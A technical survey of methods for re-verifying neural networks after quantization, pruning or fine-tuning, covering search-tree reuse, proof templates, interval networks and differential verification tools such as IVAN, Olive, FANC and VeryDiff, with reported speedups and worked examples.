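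A few hard properties account for most of the saving. On the fully connected MNIST network with 16-bit weights, 86 of the 98 solved properties had needed trees of at most five nodes, and IVAN cut their total time only from 19 seconds to 18. The total time for the other 12 fell from 160 seconds to 23. One of them went from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because pruning reduced a tree of 345 nodes to 14 leaves. Without this property, the speedup would be about 2.7 instead of 4.43. Each of the other settings has at most 12 hard properties that the ordinary verifier could solve, and some have only one, so the figures in the table are rough.

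Reordering alone did better than reuse alone in nine of the ten quantization settings. In one setting, the wide CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, reuse alone was slower than starting over (0.75 times as fast). Knowing which units are worth splitting seems to carry over to the new version better than the exact tree does. Combining reuse and reordering did better than either alone in nine of the ten settings.

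IVAN achieved larger speedups on ACAS Xu, at 9.5 times after 16-bit quantization and 3.1 times after 8-bit quantization. These networks have only five inputs, and the verifier split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. The searches were long, averaging 285 nodes in the 16-bit case, so reusing the tree could save more work. The geometric mean speedup per property was lower, at 3.8 times over both kinds of quantization, because the hardest properties dominate total times.

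### Larger changes and full retraining

With random changes of 2%, IVAN still saved time on every network. With 5%, it was much slower than starting over on the convolutional MNIST network. With 10%, the speedup was between 0.57 and 1.05, so reuse saved almost no time on one network and lost time on the other four. A speedup of 0.57 means that re-verification takes about 1.75 times as long as an ordinary search.

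An old tree can slow a verifier down because the search never undoes a split. If three bounding calls would be enough for the new version but the old tree has 100 leaves, the verifier makes 100 calls. A useless split near the root also forces the verifier to do much of the remaining work twice, once on each side. Developers could limit the slowdown by running a search from scratch alongside the one that reuses the tree and stopping at the first answer, which takes at most about twice the machine time of the faster search.

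Independent random changes probably make reuse harder than fine-tuning would, since training tends to preserve what the network already does well. According to the paper, even the 2% test changes a network more overall than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning usually does.

The stress test is probably too gentle to represent full retraining, though, which Ugare and colleagues did not test. Retraining from scratch reassigns the units' roles, so the record of how useful it was to split unit 17 is worthless. The old tree would still be a valid starting point, but there is no reason to expect it to be a good one. Trees of input cuts, as in the ACAS Xu experiments, might work better after full retraining because their labels refer to input ranges and not to hidden units, but that would also need a test.

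The experiments also do not cover a long series of updates. A verifier could save a new tree after each update, so that only the latest change matters. Pruning would then also be important because plain reuse only adds splits and can never shrink the tree.

### Searching first where a violation is likely

IVAN has to verify every leaf if the property is true, so the order in which it checks them matters only when the property is false. A single violation then ends the search, which finishes sooner if a leaf containing one is checked first. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool based on this observation.

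Olive ranks the old leaves by depth and by their old lower bound. At a deeper leaf, the verifier has split more units, so the bound has less error and a candidate counterexample is more likely to be real. A leaf with a lower old bound came closer to failing before the update, so it is more likely to fail after it. In the paper's small example, the four old leaves are equally deep and have bounds of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Olive starts with the leaf at 0.5 and finds a violation in one call, while IVAN needs three calls and a search from scratch needs six.

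One version of Olive is greedy and always continues with the deepest leaf, using the bound to break ties. A second version sometimes tries less promising leaves too, in case the update has made the old ranking misleading. It treats the choice of leaf as a multi-armed bandit problem and gives a bonus to leaves it has tried less often.

The Olive paper tested both versions of Olive on 1,445 problems from 15 networks altered by 8-bit quantization or by pruning between 0.1% and 12% of the weights. The robustness radii were chosen to make the original proof hard, so most of the old trees had 100 to 500 nodes. On these problems, IVAN was 1.59 to 3.59 times as fast as plain branch and bound, which broadly confirms the original results. Both versions of Olive had a higher average speedup than IVAN on 14 of the 15 networks, usually between 2 and 8, and in one case about 35.

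Nearly all of Olive's speed advantage over IVAN came from false properties, and the two tools were about equally fast on true ones. Olive therefore detects sooner that an update has broken something, but takes about as long as IVAN to confirm that an update is safe with respect to the properties being checked.

The average speedups also don't show that Olive solved fewer hard problems than IVAN. Across the 15 networks, IVAN solved 105 problems that plain branch and bound could not solve within the 1,000-second time limit, while greedy Olive solved 78 and the other version solved 85. This may be because Olive starts from all of the old leaves and keeps the ordinary splitting heuristic, so it lacks IVAN's pruning and reordering. It should be possible to combine the two methods.

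Zhang and colleagues also found a much sharper limit than the earlier stress test had. On two CIFAR-10 networks, both tools still saved time with 3% of the weights pruned. At 7%, the speedup fell to 0.07 on one network and 0.13 on the other, and at 12% it fell to 0.02 and 0.03. A speedup of 0.02 means reuse took 50 times as long as starting over. On the smaller MNIST networks, both tools still saved time at 12%, so no single threshold applies to every network.

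They don't explain the collapse, but heavy pruning may have changed the networks so much that a single bounding call settled many properties, while IVAN and Olive still worked through dozens or hundreds of old leaves. That would fit the numbers and explain why all three incremental methods have identical speedups in these rows. If so, the verifier could avoid most of the loss by trying the undivided problem once before it turns to the old tree.

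A more serious doubt is that all of these speedups are relative to a verifier that solves a linear program for every bound on an ordinary processor. Zhang and colleagues also tested α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, and found it hardly faster than plain branch and bound on most networks. But they list 60 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor for their test machine, and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from a graphics processor. Developers who have one may gain more by switching verifiers than by reusing a tree. In principle they could do both. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the two approaches as independent but leaves open how to combine them.

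### Facts that hold for one network only

A saved tree lists cases to examine. A verifier could save more work by storing conclusions that let it skip some cases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this for a series of questions about one unchanged network. Such series are common, for example when a verifier has to try many radii to find the largest one at which an image is robust. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also deals with repeated questions about one network, but its verifier stores the leaves, as IVAN does, and starts the next search from them.

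In the method of Elsaleh and colleagues, the verifier records a *conflict* whenever it proves that a combination of on/off states, such as "unit 3 on and unit 8 off", contains no violation. For the next question, a SAT solver (a program that reasons about logical formulas) rules out every case that includes this combination. The solver can also infer that if the search has already assumed unit 3 is on, any violation must have unit 8 on.

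The old conflicts are valid if the new question is a *refinement* of the old one, meaning that the network is the same and the new sets of inputs and forbidden outputs lie inside the old sets. Any violation of the new question would then violate the old one too, with the same units on and off. So a verifier checking a radius of 0.05 can reuse conflicts from 0.1, but not from 0.02. For the same reason, when developers have to enlarge the verified set because of monitoring, the old conflicts cannot be reused on the added inputs.

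The gains were moderate. When Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the robustness radius of 1,000 MNIST images, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a 1.35× speedup, and the number of images solved in time rose from 160 to 185. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, where the verifier repeatedly cut the input range in half, the speedup was 1.92×. In a third task, finding a small set of pixels that is enough to fix the network's answer, the sets shrank by only half a percent on average.

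An update to the weights breaks the argument, because a conflict is a claim about what the network computes. In the hand-worked network with $w = 1$, the lower bound on the right half is 0.5, so a verifier can record that there is no violation with the second unit on. After the update to $w = 5$, the second unit is on at $x = 1$ and the output there is $f(1) = 2 \cdot 1 - 5 \cdot 0.5 = -0.5$, which is a violation. A verifier that still relied on the old conflict would skip the right half, prove the left half, and declare a false property true. A stale tree never causes this error, since it only determines how the verifier divides up the work.

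After an update, the verifier can re-check a conflict with one bounding call by fixing the same units in the same states and computing a bound with the new weights. However, Elsaleh and colleagues record every split that led to each conflict, including splits that may not have mattered. Re-checking all the conflicts from a finished proof would therefore be roughly the same as bounding all of its leaves again, which IVAN already does.

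Shorter conflicts would be more useful because each would rule out more cases with a single check. A group at the South Korean university POSTECH is working on this for similar networks. Its project page, *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, describes a database of such conflicts, reduced to the units that mattered. In October 2025 the group was still looking for an efficient way to do the reduction and had not published any speedups.

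## Reusing intermediate bounds across versions

A saved search tree is only a list of cases, so IVAN has to compute new bounds for them after every update. A verifier can also save a region of values at an intermediate layer that it has proved lead to a safe output. If the ranges for a new query at that layer fall inside the region, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

### Proof templates

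In a network with $L$ layers, a *proof template* at layer $k$ is a set $T$ of values for that layer's units, for which the verifier has proved that layers $k+1$ to $L$ always produce a safe output. For a new query, the verifier computes ranges only up to layer $k$. If these ranges lie inside $T$, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier continues to the output as usual.

In the hand-worked network with $w = 1$, the output is $2h_1 - h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the values of the two hidden units. Let $T$ be the box with $h_1$ between 0.25 and 1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5. The output is at least $2 \cdot 0.25 - 0.5 = 0$ everywhere in $T$, so $T$ is a template. A query about inputs from 0.3 to 0.6 gives $h_1$ between 0.3 and 0.6 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.1, so it fits inside $T$. A query about inputs from 0 to 0.5 does not fit, because $h_1$ can be 0.

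Templates are useful when many queries are similar. Suppose an attacker can repaint any 2×2 patch of a 28×28 image. The patch has 27 × 27 = 729 possible positions, and the verifier treats each as a separate query. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) credit Fischer and colleagues with the idea of sharing proofs between such queries on one network, which reduced the computation needed for verification by a factor of up to 2.9.

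To build a template, the verifier searches for the most noise around the image for which it can still prove the property. It then computes the ranges at layer $k$ for that much noise and widens them as far as the proof allows. Templates are usually boxes, because comparing intervals is quick. A template built from faint noise over the whole image often also covers changes confined to a patch, since later layers tend to map different disturbances of an image to similar values.

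### Moving templates to a new version

An update can stop a template from working in two ways. If it changes $w$ to 1.5, the lower bound on the box becomes $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$, so $T$ is no longer a template, though a smaller box starting at $h_1 = 0.375$ still is. If the update instead raises the first unit's input weight from 1 to 1.1, the template remains valid because the layer after it has not changed. But the query about inputs from 0.5 to 1 no longer fits in the box, because $h_1$ can now reach 1.1. In this case, extending the box to 1.1 fixes the problem and leaves the lower bound at 0.

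*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) automates this kind of repair in a tool called FANC. FANC runs the original image through the new version up to layer $k$, puts a small box around the resulting point, and enlarges each template to include that box. This takes little time because it involves a single image and no ranges. FANC then checks every enlarged template against the new weights of the later layers and discards those that fail. The enlargement is a guess, but this check prevents a bad guess from leading to a false proof. The overall speedup was 1.5 times with this adjustment and 1.26 times without it.

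FANC's speedup on quantized networks had a median of 1.55 and a maximum of 4.1, excluding the time spent building templates on the original network. For the total time to verify the original and one quantized version, including template building, the speedup was between 0.99 and 2.35.

Part of this gain comes from sharing templates among queries on the same version, which doesn't require an old proof. The old version supplies the templates, and the published times allow a rough estimate of how much time that saves. The table gives seconds per image for queries that change three random pixels, after quantization to 16-bit floating point. The last column adds the time for building templates, assuming fresh templates would match about as many queries as transferred ones.

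| Network | No templates | Transferred templates | Fresh templates (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 41.4 | 13.7 | 24.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 47.8 | 27.8 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 72.3 | 48.1 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 142.9 | 104.4 | 136.1 |

Nearly all of the saving on the CIFAR-10 networks depends on having templates from the old version, whereas on the MNIST networks, sharing within the new version alone would save a good deal.

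Larger updates leave fewer usable templates. After 8-bit quantization, only 28% of the templates for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network were still valid, and on the three-pixel queries FANC was no faster than verifying the network from scratch.

Ugare and colleagues also pruned each network in steps of 10%, using the original templates throughout. On the fully connected MNIST network, the speedup stayed near 2.8 until 60% of the weights were gone, then dropped to 1.09 at 70%. They suggest predicting such drops from the largest relative change in any layer's output on sample images, which takes little compute to measure. This seems to work within one network but not across networks. At a change of 0.16, the speedup had dropped to 1.09 on the fully connected network but was still 1.48 on the convolutional one.

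A failed attempt at reuse wastes much less time here than with search trees. In the pruning tests, FANC's worst speedup was 0.97, or about 3% slower than starting over, whereas tree reuse was up to 50 times slower. When no template matches, the verifier has wasted little more than the time spent on the comparison, because it needs the ranges up to layer $k$ anyway.

FANC does not speed up the verification of ordinary local robustness, where every pixel may change a little, because each image needs only one query and building a template takes more computation than answering it. FANC also relies on an incomplete verifier, which may fail to prove many true properties. All the test networks were robustly trained, because the verifier failed on most others even before quantization.

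### Saving a region at every layer

Cheng and Yan assume that the first proof left a region at each layer, $S_1, \dots, S_n$. Layer $i+1$ maps everything in $S_i$ into $S_{i+1}$, and $S_n$ contains only safe outputs. After fine-tuning, the property still holds if

- the new first layer maps every input in the specification into $S_1$,
- each later layer up to $n-1$ maps the old region before it into the old region after it, and
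- the new last layer maps $S_{n-1}$ into the safe outputs.

Each condition concerns one layer, so separate machines can check them all at once. But the conditions are very strict if the regions are boxes from plain interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a single unit whose inputs vary independently, so if an update raises the unit's maximum at all, the new range no longer fits the old box. In a layer with hundreds of units, this will happen to at least one unit after almost any update, unless the saved boxes were made larger than necessary.

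Cheng and Yan therefore also allow the verifier to keep only some of the regions and check several layers together with a more precise method. Interval arithmetic overestimates ranges across two or more layers, so the true range may fit inside the saved region even if the computed one doesn't. In their example, the network is unchanged, but two inputs that used to vary from −1 to 1 may now reach 1.1. The saved range of a unit in the second layer is 0 to 12, and interval arithmetic now gives a maximum of 12.4. An exact solver finds that the true maximum is 6.2, so the values stay inside the saved range and the rest of the old proof still applies.

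If the check fails at one layer, the verifier can compute a larger region there and carry it through the later layers until the result fits inside an old region again. If it never fits, the verifier may have to start over.

When the range of inputs widens, the verifier can also use a *Lipschitz constant* $\ell$, a number such that outputs differ by at most $\ell$ times the distance between the inputs. Suppose $\ell = 100$ and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one. The output can then move at most 2 beyond its old range. If that range was 1 to 8, the new one lies between −1 and 10, which is acceptable if the safe outputs are −10 to 10. This argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning, because $\ell$ was computed for the old weights.

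A *network abstraction* is a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. It can remain valid after fine-tuning. If the verifier proved a property for the abstraction, that property also holds for the fine-tuned network, provided the abstraction's possible outputs include all of that network's too. Reusing the proof therefore requires showing that they do.

Cheng and Yan tested the saved regions on a model car that steers by camera. They fine-tuned its network four times in succession but kept the convolutional layers fixed, and verified only the layers after them. Re-verification took 0.16–5.27% of the original time for a wider input range and 4.19–37.52% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figures include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total machine time was smaller. The property held in every version, so the results don't show how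 long re-verification takes when an update breaks it.

### Intervals around the weights

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) considers networks that keep learning while in use, such as a robot's model of how a person will move. Verification of these networks has to keep up with their training.

One of their methods keeps the old cuts of the input range, much as IVAN can. Another replaces each weight with an interval around its current value and verifies this *interval network* once. Every version whose weights all lie within the intervals is then safe without further bounding. In the hand-worked network, if $w$ can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the output on the right half of the input range is at least $1 - 1.5/2 = 0.25$. Wider intervals cover more updates but loosen the bounds. If an update moves any weight outside its interval,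 the verifier has to build a new interval network.

If training changes only the last layer, the verifier can also save the ranges at the layer before it and recompute just the final step.

The main test used a network with nine inputs and four layers, which received one small training step before each of 100 verifications. These are the average times in seconds:

| Weights that changed | From scratch | Old cuts | Old cuts, interval network | Old cuts, interval network, saved ranges |
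| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 11.55 | 3.90 | 0.43 | not applicable |
| Last layer only | 11.40 | 3.94 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Wei and Liu's reported speedup of up to 100 times comes from the 0.12-second result in the bottom row, which is about 94 times as fast as starting over. That result required all three methods and an update to the last layer only. The speedup was about 27 times when all weights changed, and just under 10 times on an image classifier.

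The updates were also tiny, with no weight moving by more than about 0.0005 in a step. Wei and Liu set the intervals at five times the largest step, so one proof could cover several versions. A full fine-tuning run may consist of thousands of steps, and intervals wide enough to cover all of them would probably give useless bounds. The verifier also proved the property for only about 94% of the inputs, with or without reuse.

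### When templates save time

Das and colleagues work out when templates are worth using at all. Suppose there are $r$ queries about one image, and computing ranges for one layer takes time $\nu$ per query. Without templates, the total time is $rL\nu$. With $m$ templates at layer $k$, it has these parts:

- Building the templates takes $\lambda m L \nu$, where $\lambda$ is the cost of building one template, measured in full queries.
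- Each query takes $k\nu$ to reach layer $k$.
- Comparing a query with the templates takes $\eta m$, where $\eta$ is the time for one comparison.
- If a fraction $\rho$ of the queries match a template, the remaining layers take $(1-\rho)(L-k)\nu$ per query on average.

Adding these up over all queries and dividing by $rL\nu$ gives the new time as a fraction of the old one:

$$\lambda\frac{m}{r} + \frac{k}{L} + \frac{\eta m}{L\nu} + (1-\rho)\frac{L-k}{L}.$$

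Since $k/L$ and $(L-k)/L$ add up to 1, the speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda\dfrac{m}{r} + \dfrac{\eta m}{L\nu} - \rho\,\dfrac{L-k}{L}}.$$

Suppose building templates adds 4% to verification time and comparing adds 2%, in a network with $L = 7$ and templates at layer $k = 2$. If 80% of the queries match, the speedup is $S = 1/(1.06 - 0.8 \cdot 5/7) \approx 2.05$. If only 5% match, $S \approx 0.98$, so the templates slow verification slightly. The break-even match rate is $0.06 \cdot 7/5 = 0.084$, so templates don't have to match often to save time.

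The speedup can never exceed $L/k$, here 3.5, because every query still has to pass through the first $k$ layers. Templates at layer 5 could give a speedup of at most 1.4, even if every query matched. FANC also can't help with a single query per image. Ugare and colleagues typically needed 5 to 10 attempts to build one template, so with $r = 1$ the building term in the formula is at least about 5 on its own.

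### Why some networks never benefit

The match rate depends on which ReLUs are *unstable* for a query, meaning that their input ranges straddle zero. If a query's ranges lie inside a template's, every unit that is unstable for the query is also unstable in the template. A template that covers many queries therefore includes the unstable units of all of them.

Suppose a layer has 200 units and each query leaves 10 of them unstable. If these are always the same 10, a template covering all the queries needs only 10 unstable units. If each query leaves a different 10 unstable, a template covering 20 queries has all 200 unstable. Each unstable unit loosens the bounds in later layers, so the verifier will probably fail to prove anything from such a template. Using more templates doesn't solve the problem, since each one takes time to build and compare.

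Das and colleagues measure this with *jointly stable neurons*, the fraction of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a share $p$ of the queries. They tested six training methods on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10, with 100 images per network and 1,000 queries per image, each changing between 1 and 30 pixels. Templates matched few queries where the fraction fell quickly as $p$ rose, which usually happened in the first layer. They matched more queries in later layers.

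Match rates also depended heavily on how the networks were trained. Networks trained to be easy to certify generally had higher match rates than networks with standard training or training against simulated attacks. On CIFAR-10, networks with either of those other types of training had low match rates at every layer, even in early layers where most units were jointly stable. A good match rate requires joint stability, but the ranges must also fit inside the template.

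FastCert, the tool Das and colleagues built on these findings, first tests one, two or four templates at each promising layer on 200 sample queries per image. It keeps a setting only if the match rate exceeds the break-even value. If no setting does, it verifies without templates.

Across 48 combinations of network, query generator and bounding method, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier practice of putting one template at each of layers 2 and 3, and it was faster in 46 of them. Its best speedup over using no templates was 2.10 times. Where templates didn't help, FastCert was on average 1.6% slower than using no templates, while the earlier practice was 10.1% slower.

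On one MNIST network, FastCert raised the match rate from 0.5% to 88.7% but was only 1.17 times as fast as verification without templates. The formula implies that most of those matches came late in the network, where few layers were left to skip.

The study varies the queries and the training methods but doesn't follow a network through successive retrained versions. Its results still show how little time an old template may save when a network is re-verified. FastCert had 75,000 queries per image. Even if building a template takes as long as ten queries, building four adds only about 0.05% to the total time, so reusing them from an earlier version would save almost nothing. Transferred templates matter more with a few hundred queries per image, as in FANC's tests. After retraining from scratch, they would probably be useless at any number of queries, because each interval in the box would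 apply to a unit with a different role.

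## Proving that the new network stays close to the old one

Search trees and proof templates help a verifier prove the old property again. *Differential verification* instead proves that the new network's outputs stay within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the old network's outputs for every input in the region. (This $\varepsilon$ is a distance between outputs, not the radius around an image.) If the old network satisfied the property by a large enough margin, the new network satisfies it too.

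### How much change a guarantee can absorb

Suppose the old proof showed that the correct class leads every other class by at least $m$ throughout the region, and the update moves each output by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the correct class loses $\varepsilon$ and a rival gains $\varepsilon$, so the lead is still at least

$$m - 2\varepsilon.$$

With $m = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the new lead is at least 0.2, so the guarantee holds. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.2, so the new network may or may not have kept the property. For example, an update that adds 0.5 to every score doesn't change any lead, so the property still holds. A verifier can prove this by bounding the change in the lead directly.

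The rule needs a good value for $m$, and an ordinary proof may not supply one, because the verifier only had to show that the lead is positive. In the hand-worked network with $w = 1$, the saved lower bound on the right half is 0.5, but the true minimum there is 1. An update to $w = 3$ lowers the output on that half by up to 1. (With a single output and a fixed threshold, the loss is $\varepsilon$, not $2\varepsilon$.) The saved bound gives $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, which is too low to prove the property for the updated network, while the true minimum gives $1 - 1 = 0$, which is just enough. Developers who expect updates therefore have a reason to use extra machine time on the first proof to get a tighter bound.

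Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, prove a theorem that applies the same rule in the opposite direction, from a pruned network to the original. They want to run verification on Ising machines, and they prune the network because this specialised optimisation hardware can handle only a few variables. Suppose the two networks' outputs differ by at most $\tau$ throughout the region. If the pruned network's lead is always more than $2\tau$ there, the original is robust. If the lead is $-2\tau$ or lower at some input, the original is not robust. With $\tau = 0.1$, the original is robust if the pruned network's smallest lead is 0.35, not robust if it is −0.25, and could be either if it is 0.15.

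The argument is symmetric, so developers can also use it to carry a guarantee from the original network to the pruned one. It is useful only if $\tau$ is small, and a tight bound on the difference is hard to get. The main experiments of Li and colleagues test other parts of their framework.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

The obvious method, bounding each network separately and subtracting, gives very loose bounds on the difference between them. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020), which introduced differential verification for neural networks, gives an example in which a developer rounds the weights of a small network to whole numbers. The first hidden unit receives $1.9x_1 - 2.1x_2$ before the rounding and $2x_1 - 2x_2$ after it, where $x_1$ lies between 4 and 6 and $x_2$ between 1 and 5. The old range is −2.9 to 9.3 and the new one is −2 to 10. Subtracting these ranges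 bounds the difference only between −11.3 and 12.9, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. The actual difference is $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

Merging the two networks into one that computes $f'(x) - f(x)$ lets a general verifier account for their shared input. But wherever a ReLU may be on or off, the verifier has to approximate it in each half of the merged network, and the two errors don't cancel. Paulsen and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a network, whose difference is zero. One general verifier, ReluVal, timed out after several hours, and another, DeepPoly, could not prove this however long it ran. Their own tool, ReluDiff, needed less than a second.

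ReluDiff analyses both networks in lock-step. At every layer it computes ranges for the old values $h$, ranges for the new values $h'$, and ranges for the difference $h' - h$. If the next layer has weights $W$ in the old network and $W'$ in the new one, the difference after multiplying by the weights is

$$W'h' - Wh = W'(h' - h) + (W' - W)h.$$

The term $W'(h' - h)$ carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and $(W' - W)h$ adds the effect of this layer's weight changes. If the networks are identical, both terms are zero at every layer, however wide the ranges of $h$ and $h'$ are.

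The difference then passes through the ReLUs. If a unit is on in both networks, the difference stays the same, and if it is off in both, the difference becomes zero. When the unit's state is undecided, the tool can still bound the difference because a ReLU never increases the gap between two numbers. In the example, the first unit may be on or off in either network, but its new input always exceeds the old one by 0.5 to 1.1. The difference between its outputs must therefore lie between 0 and 1.1, whereas subtracting the two output ranges would give −9.3 to 10.

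For this small network's output, computing each version's range separately shows only that the difference lies between −25.76 and 22.93. Analyzing the merged network narrows this only to between −21.36 and 19.13, while ReluDiff's first pass narrows it to between −0.53 and 6.81. If that is still too wide, ReluDiff halves one input's range and repeats the analysis on both parts. It picks an input whose effect differs a lot between the two networks, which may not be the input with the most effect on the output. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 test properties, and no other tool proved more than 413.

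ReluDiff still loses precision at undecided units, where it often replaces an expression in the inputs with two constants. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) uses sloping bounds there instead. It also treats the difference at some early units as a new variable, so that its error can partly cancel in later layers. In one test on handwritten digits, 21 pixels could take any value, and the update had shortened the weights from 32 to 16 bits. NeuroDiff proved all 100 cases, while an improved version of ReluDiff proved 30.

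### VeryDiff and its measured speedups

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, describes the possible values with *zonotopes*, which represent each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each between −1 and 1. An input between 0 and 1, for example, becomes $0.5 + 0.5e_1$. Two units that depend on this input share the term $e_1$, so the shared part cancels when the verifier subtracts one from the other. Each undecided ReLU adds a new noise term to cover the approximation error.

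VeryDiff computes a zonotope for each network and a *differential zonotope* for the difference between them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit using two identical copies of a tiny network with one undecided unit. Each copy adds its own noise term for that unit, with weight 0.5. Subtracting the two zonotopes leaves $0.5e' - 0.5e''$, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The differential zonotope starts at zero and stays exactly zero through to the output because the two copies have the same weights.

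A unit can be on, off or undecided in each network, which makes nine combinations. The differential zonotope needs a new noise term in only three of them. When the final bounds are too wide, VeryDiff splits the input ranges, as ReluDiff does. VeryDiff outperformed complete verifiers at proving that networks are close, although it is not complete itself.

The table gives the main results. In the ACAS Xu and MNIST tests, the new network was a pruned version of the old one. NeuroDiff checks only one output, so it has its own rows. Each median covers only the queries that both tools solved.

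| Networks | Requirement | Queries | Other tool | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by other tool | Median speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | all outputs within 0.05 | 306 | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15.4 |
| ACAS Xu | one output within 0.05 | 338 | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43.1 |
| MNIST | all outputs within 1 | 701 | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 516.9 |
| MNIST | one output within 1 | 1,089 | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |
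| Particle physics | same class if confident | 1,600 | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | 324.5 |

The particle-physics networks sort the sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five types. They must be very small to keep up with the data, which makes pruning attractive. The median speedup of over 300 on these networks is based on at most 18 queries, because α,β-CROWN proved no more than that. Teuber and colleagues warn that the MNIST figure of 516.9 may be exaggerated, since their settings made α,β-CROWN spend 80% of its time refining bounds. They also ran every tool on a single processor thread, which removed the advantage α,β-CROWN gets from a graphics processor.

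Tracking the difference accounts for only part of the gain. With tracking switched off, VeryDiff proved 149 ACAS Xu queries instead of 150, and 73 particle-physics queries instead of 77, but on the pruned MNIST networks the number fell from 352 to 23. The MNIST networks have 784 inputs, so splitting input ranges one at a time probably achieves little, and tight bounds on the difference matter much more. α,β-CROWN found 110 violations on MNIST, against VeryDiff's 62, so it makes sense to run an attack before attempting a proof.

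All of these speedups are between tools that check whether two networks are close. They don't show that proving closeness is faster than proving the old property again on the new network, which is a bigger gap in the evidence for re-verification. VeryDiff has to compute the new network's ranges anyway, and those may already be enough to settle a single robustness query. Proving closeness looks more attractive when there are many properties, because one bound on the difference between the networks over a large region preserves every guarantee inside it that has a sufficient margin.

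### Why "always the same class" gains nothing

Users of a compressed classifier often care only about the class it chooses. *Top-1 equivalence* requires both networks to choose the same class for every input in the region. Similar scores don't guarantee this, because two networks' scores can be very similar while their highest-scoring classes differ.

Tracking the difference between the old and new networks did not help VeryDiff on two sets of MNIST queries. VeryDiff proved 1,401 and 885 cases with tracking and 1,433 and 895 without it. Queries that both versions solved typically took longer with tracking.

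This follows from the transfer rule. Top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where the old network's top two classes score almost equally. For these inputs $m$ is close to zero, so $m - 2\varepsilon$ is negative even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The verifier must then use the ranges of the new network's outputs, and the time it spent bounding the difference is wasted. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification whatever kind of bounds it uses. On large regions, Top-1 equivalence is usually false anyway, because pruning almost always shifts the boundary between classes slightly.

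Their alternative is *δ-Top-1 equivalence*. The new network has to choose the same class only where the old network's confidence is at least $\delta$. Confidence is the output of the softmax function, which turns scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive shares that add up to 1, with class $i$ receiving a share proportional to $e^{z_i}$. If class $i$ has at least the share $\delta$, any other class $j$ has at most $1 - \delta$, and therefore

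$$z_i - z_j \ge \ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

A confidence threshold thus guarantees a margin. For $\delta = 0.9$ the margin is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so the class can't change unless some output moves by more than 1.09. For $\delta = 0.5$ the margin is zero, and tracking the difference again doesn't help.

With more than two classes, the inequality also admits some inputs with lower confidence. If one of five classes leads each of the others by exactly $\ln 9$, its confidence is only $9/13 \approx 0.69$. VeryDiff checks these inputs too, which is safe but can produce false alarms. This was rarely a problem in the particle-physics test. VeryDiff initially raised a false alarm on 62 queries, but it then found a real violation on 52 of them.

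Tracking helps most at moderate thresholds. In one test, a particle-physics network had lost 10% of its hidden units and then trained for one more pass through the data. VeryDiff proved equivalence at $\delta = 0.9$ in 300 seconds with tracking. Without it, VeryDiff had covered 19% of the input region when it timed out at 600 seconds. At thresholds very close to 1, so few inputs remain that the simpler analysis does about as well.

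### Comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one

Proving that two ReLU networks' outputs stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other is coNP-complete, the same worst-case difficulty as verifying a single network. Teuber and colleagues proved that Top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete. The witness for a violation is again a list of which ReLUs are on and off. With those states fixed, checking the violation only requires solving a linear program.

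The hardness proof turns an ordinary verification problem into a comparison of two networks. One always chooses class 1, and the other chooses class 2 exactly when its input violates the original property. The networks are equivalent only if the property is true. For δ-Top-1 equivalence, the paper proves coNP-hardness but not coNP-completeness, because the exponentials in softmax cannot be encoded in a linear program.

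The networks in that construction behave very differently, but networks with similar weights can also be hard to compare. In the earlier example, the output of a hard network $f$ is multiplied by a weight $c$. Suppose an update raises $c$ from 0 to 0.001. To prove that the output moved by less than 0.005, a verifier has to prove that $|f(x)| < 5$ for every input, which can be as hard as any verification problem.

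### Compression and retraining

Compression is the natural use for this method, because developers want a compressed network to behave like the original. *SimCert* (2026), a paper on certifying compressed networks, notes that existing differential tools can handle most quantization methods. *MUC-G4* found that quantization preserves units' on/off states well, whereas pruning may make corresponding units less alike and increase the computation the search needs. The method also works for some changes other than new weights. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a version that uses polynomials as activation functions so that it can run on encrypted data.

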